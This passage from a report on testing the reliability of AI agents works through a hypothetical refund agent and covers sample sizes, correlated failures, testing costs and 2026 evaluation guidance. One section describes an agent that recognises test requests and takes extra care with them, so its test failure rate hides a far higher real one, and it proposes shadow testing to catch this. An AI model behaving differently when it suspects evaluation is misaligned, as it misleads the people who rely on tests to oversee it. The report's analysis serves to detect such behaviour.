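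NIST's mixed models also pool results. In tests of 22 language models, the mixed models usually gave narrower intervals than plain averages but required more assumptions. They can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies, but results on the table set varied more between questions and less between runs of the same question. The consistency test by Raj and colleagues assumes that every task in a set has the same expected consistency, so it doesn't allow for such differences.

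### Weighting by real use

The types also have to appear in the right proportions. Suppose 70% of refund requests concern damaged goods, 25% late deliveries and 5% orders with a discount, and the agent's failure rates are 0.02%, 0.05% and 1% respectively. The overall failure rate is 0.077%, which meets the target. If discounted orders rise to 15% during a sale and damaged goods fall to 60%, the overall rate becomes 0.17%, although the agent hasn't changed.

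The bound is also weaker when the test's mix of tasks differs from that of real requests. If the tester runs 1,000 tasks of each of the three types and none fails, the failure rate for damaged goods could still be 0.3%. Since these are 70% of requests, the overall rate could be 0.21%. If the 3,000 tasks had matched the real proportions, no failures would have given a bound of 0.1%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose HIP-LLM, a method that builds these weights into the calculation. It divides a language model's work into domains, such as law and coding, and treats them as independent. Within a domain, it uses results from one subdomain, such as Python, to inform its estimates for related ones, such as C++. It then weights the results at each level by the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that neither HiBayES nor Miller's method models the operational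 profile explicitly. Both assume that the benchmark represents it.

HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a new session without memory of earlier ones. It excludes agentic workflows, in which outcomes depend on one another through memory or tools, and treats them as needing fundamentally different models. A refund agent may still come close to meeting the assumption. Its steps within one request can depend on each other because the test counts the whole request as a single demand. Dependence between requests would violate the assumption, but the tester can remove much of it by restoring the database and deleting the agent's notes after every task. The result then applies only to an agent that the shop also resets.

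### Failures that come in bursts

If the shop doesn't reset its agent, one mistake can lead to others. The agent might save a wrong note about the refund policy and follow it until somebody deletes it. A fault in the payment service could also affect every request for an hour.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies what an assessor can claim when failures may come in bursts. It describes a system by its overall failure probability and its chance of failing right after a failure. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks overall, but has a 90% chance of failing on the next task after any failure. Its failures come in bursts of ten on average, and a burst starts about once in 10,000 tasks. This agent would have a 74% chance of completing 2,995 consecutive tasks without a failure, compared with 5% if its failures were independent.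 Ruling out such an agent at 95% confidence takes about 29,900 consecutive tasks without a failure.

In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, the independence assumption still supports a conservative claim. In others, an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system will eventually lose confidence as failure-free trials accumulate, so testing is futile.

They also found that a record with some failures can justify more confidence than a perfect one, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in bursts, and a perfect record can't provide that evidence. Apart from this effect, each additional failure greatly increases the testing required.

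For an agent, the timing of the test matters as much as its length. A thousand copies could finish 2,995 ten-minute tasks in half an hour, but every result would depend on the state of the model service and the payment system during that half hour. Spreading the same runs over several weeks costs little more and is more likely to reveal occasional faults. If the shop's agent keeps its notes from one request to the next, the tester should run whole sequences of requests and count each sequence as one trial.

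### When an agent recognises a test

None of these corrections helps if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the test. A new version of an agent might break fewer rules in a test than the old one, but also say more often that it is being tested. Its better behaviour could then come from better training, from recognising the test, or from both.

A refund request gives a model less reason to suspect a test than a staged cyberattack does, but test customers may have invented names, round amounts and unusually complete explanations. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of test requests and takes extra care with them, failing on 0.05% of the requests it recognises as tests and 0.5% of all others. It then fails on 0.095% of requests in the test, which meets the target, but on 0.5% of requests from real customers. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the 0.095% estimate more precise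 but bring it no closer to 0.5%. The test can also overstate the failure rate, if the agent takes less care because it concludes that no real money is involved.

A tester can look for this by mixing real requests with invented ones and comparing the failure rates. A better method is to give the agent a copy of each incoming request while the staff handle the originals, and compare the results. The agent sees the same customers, tools and instructions as it would in use, but its refunds don't go through. Some differences remain, since it can't ask the customer a question that the staff didn't ask.

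### What the test costs

Running the agent is often the cheapest part. In 2024, a retail conversation in tau-bench cost 61 cents, including the simulated customer. The other prices in this table are illustrative. They assume that a person earns $40 an hour, takes half an hour to write and check a new task, and needs five minutes to grade a run:

| Test | Tasks | Running the agent | Grading every run by hand | Writing the tasks |
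|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures allowed | 2,995 | $1,800 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Up to two failures | about 6,290 | $3,800 | $21,000 | $126,000 |
| Separate floors for ten types | about 53,000 | $32,000 | $177,000 | $1.1 million |

An automatic grader can remove most of the grading cost. If it misses up to 10% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of good runs, the test that allows two failures grows to about 7,000 tasks. A person rechecks the roughly 70 runs the grader flags, which costs less than $250. Building the grader and testing it with planted failures costs extra, but the developer can reuse it for later versions of the agent.

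The cost of writing tasks is harder to reduce. Tasks that need specialists can cost far more than $20 each. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. A shop with past refund requests on file doesn't have to write new ones, but somebody still has to check that staff decided each one correctly, because such errors easily get through, as the answer keys of published benchmarks show.

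When new tasks are expensive, repeated runs can save money. If a task costs $c_T$ and a run costs $c_R$, the cheapest number of runs per task is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_R}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With $20 per task, 61 cents per run and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about six runs per task. The refund claim then needs 1,748 tasks instead of 2,995, and the cost of writing and running them falls from about $62,000 to $41,000. The saving depends on knowing $\rho$. If runs of the same task always agree, 1,748 tasks only support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.17%, and the developer has paid for five extra runs per task that add no information.

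### What official guidance asks for

The official guidance on testing language models published in 2026 is mostly about benchmarks in general. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover both language models and agents. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft advises evaluators to document what they want to measure and how they will use the results. It also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and warns against claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. The draft advises evaluators to control costs and prevent cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online.

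Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft is too weak on reliability and treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because they show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random. It also calls for evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the range of severity as well as the average. Repeated runs are useful for diagnosis, but requiring five runs of every task would be wasteful for the refund claim if the shop has plenty of real requests to test.

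In its February report on statistical models, AI 800-3, NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and which assumptions they make. For the refund claim, this would mean explaining how the tester chose the requests and why it was reasonable to treat them as independent.

In July, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued joint advice for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample, though the 300-run example shows that such a sample can be far too small for rare failures. It also recommends test conditions close to real use, and numbers of tasks and runs that balance statistical power against the budget. It does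 not cover agents, but notes that many of its practices apply to them. In August, NIST (2026) introduced TEVV-Athlon, a broader framework that covers agents and that evaluators can adapt to different applications.

The Princeton researchers go further and suggest tying deployment decisions to reliability thresholds, as aviation does. A buyer who sets a tolerable failure rate and a confidence level can work out the number of trials needed before testing starts, as the assessors of the Sizewell software did.
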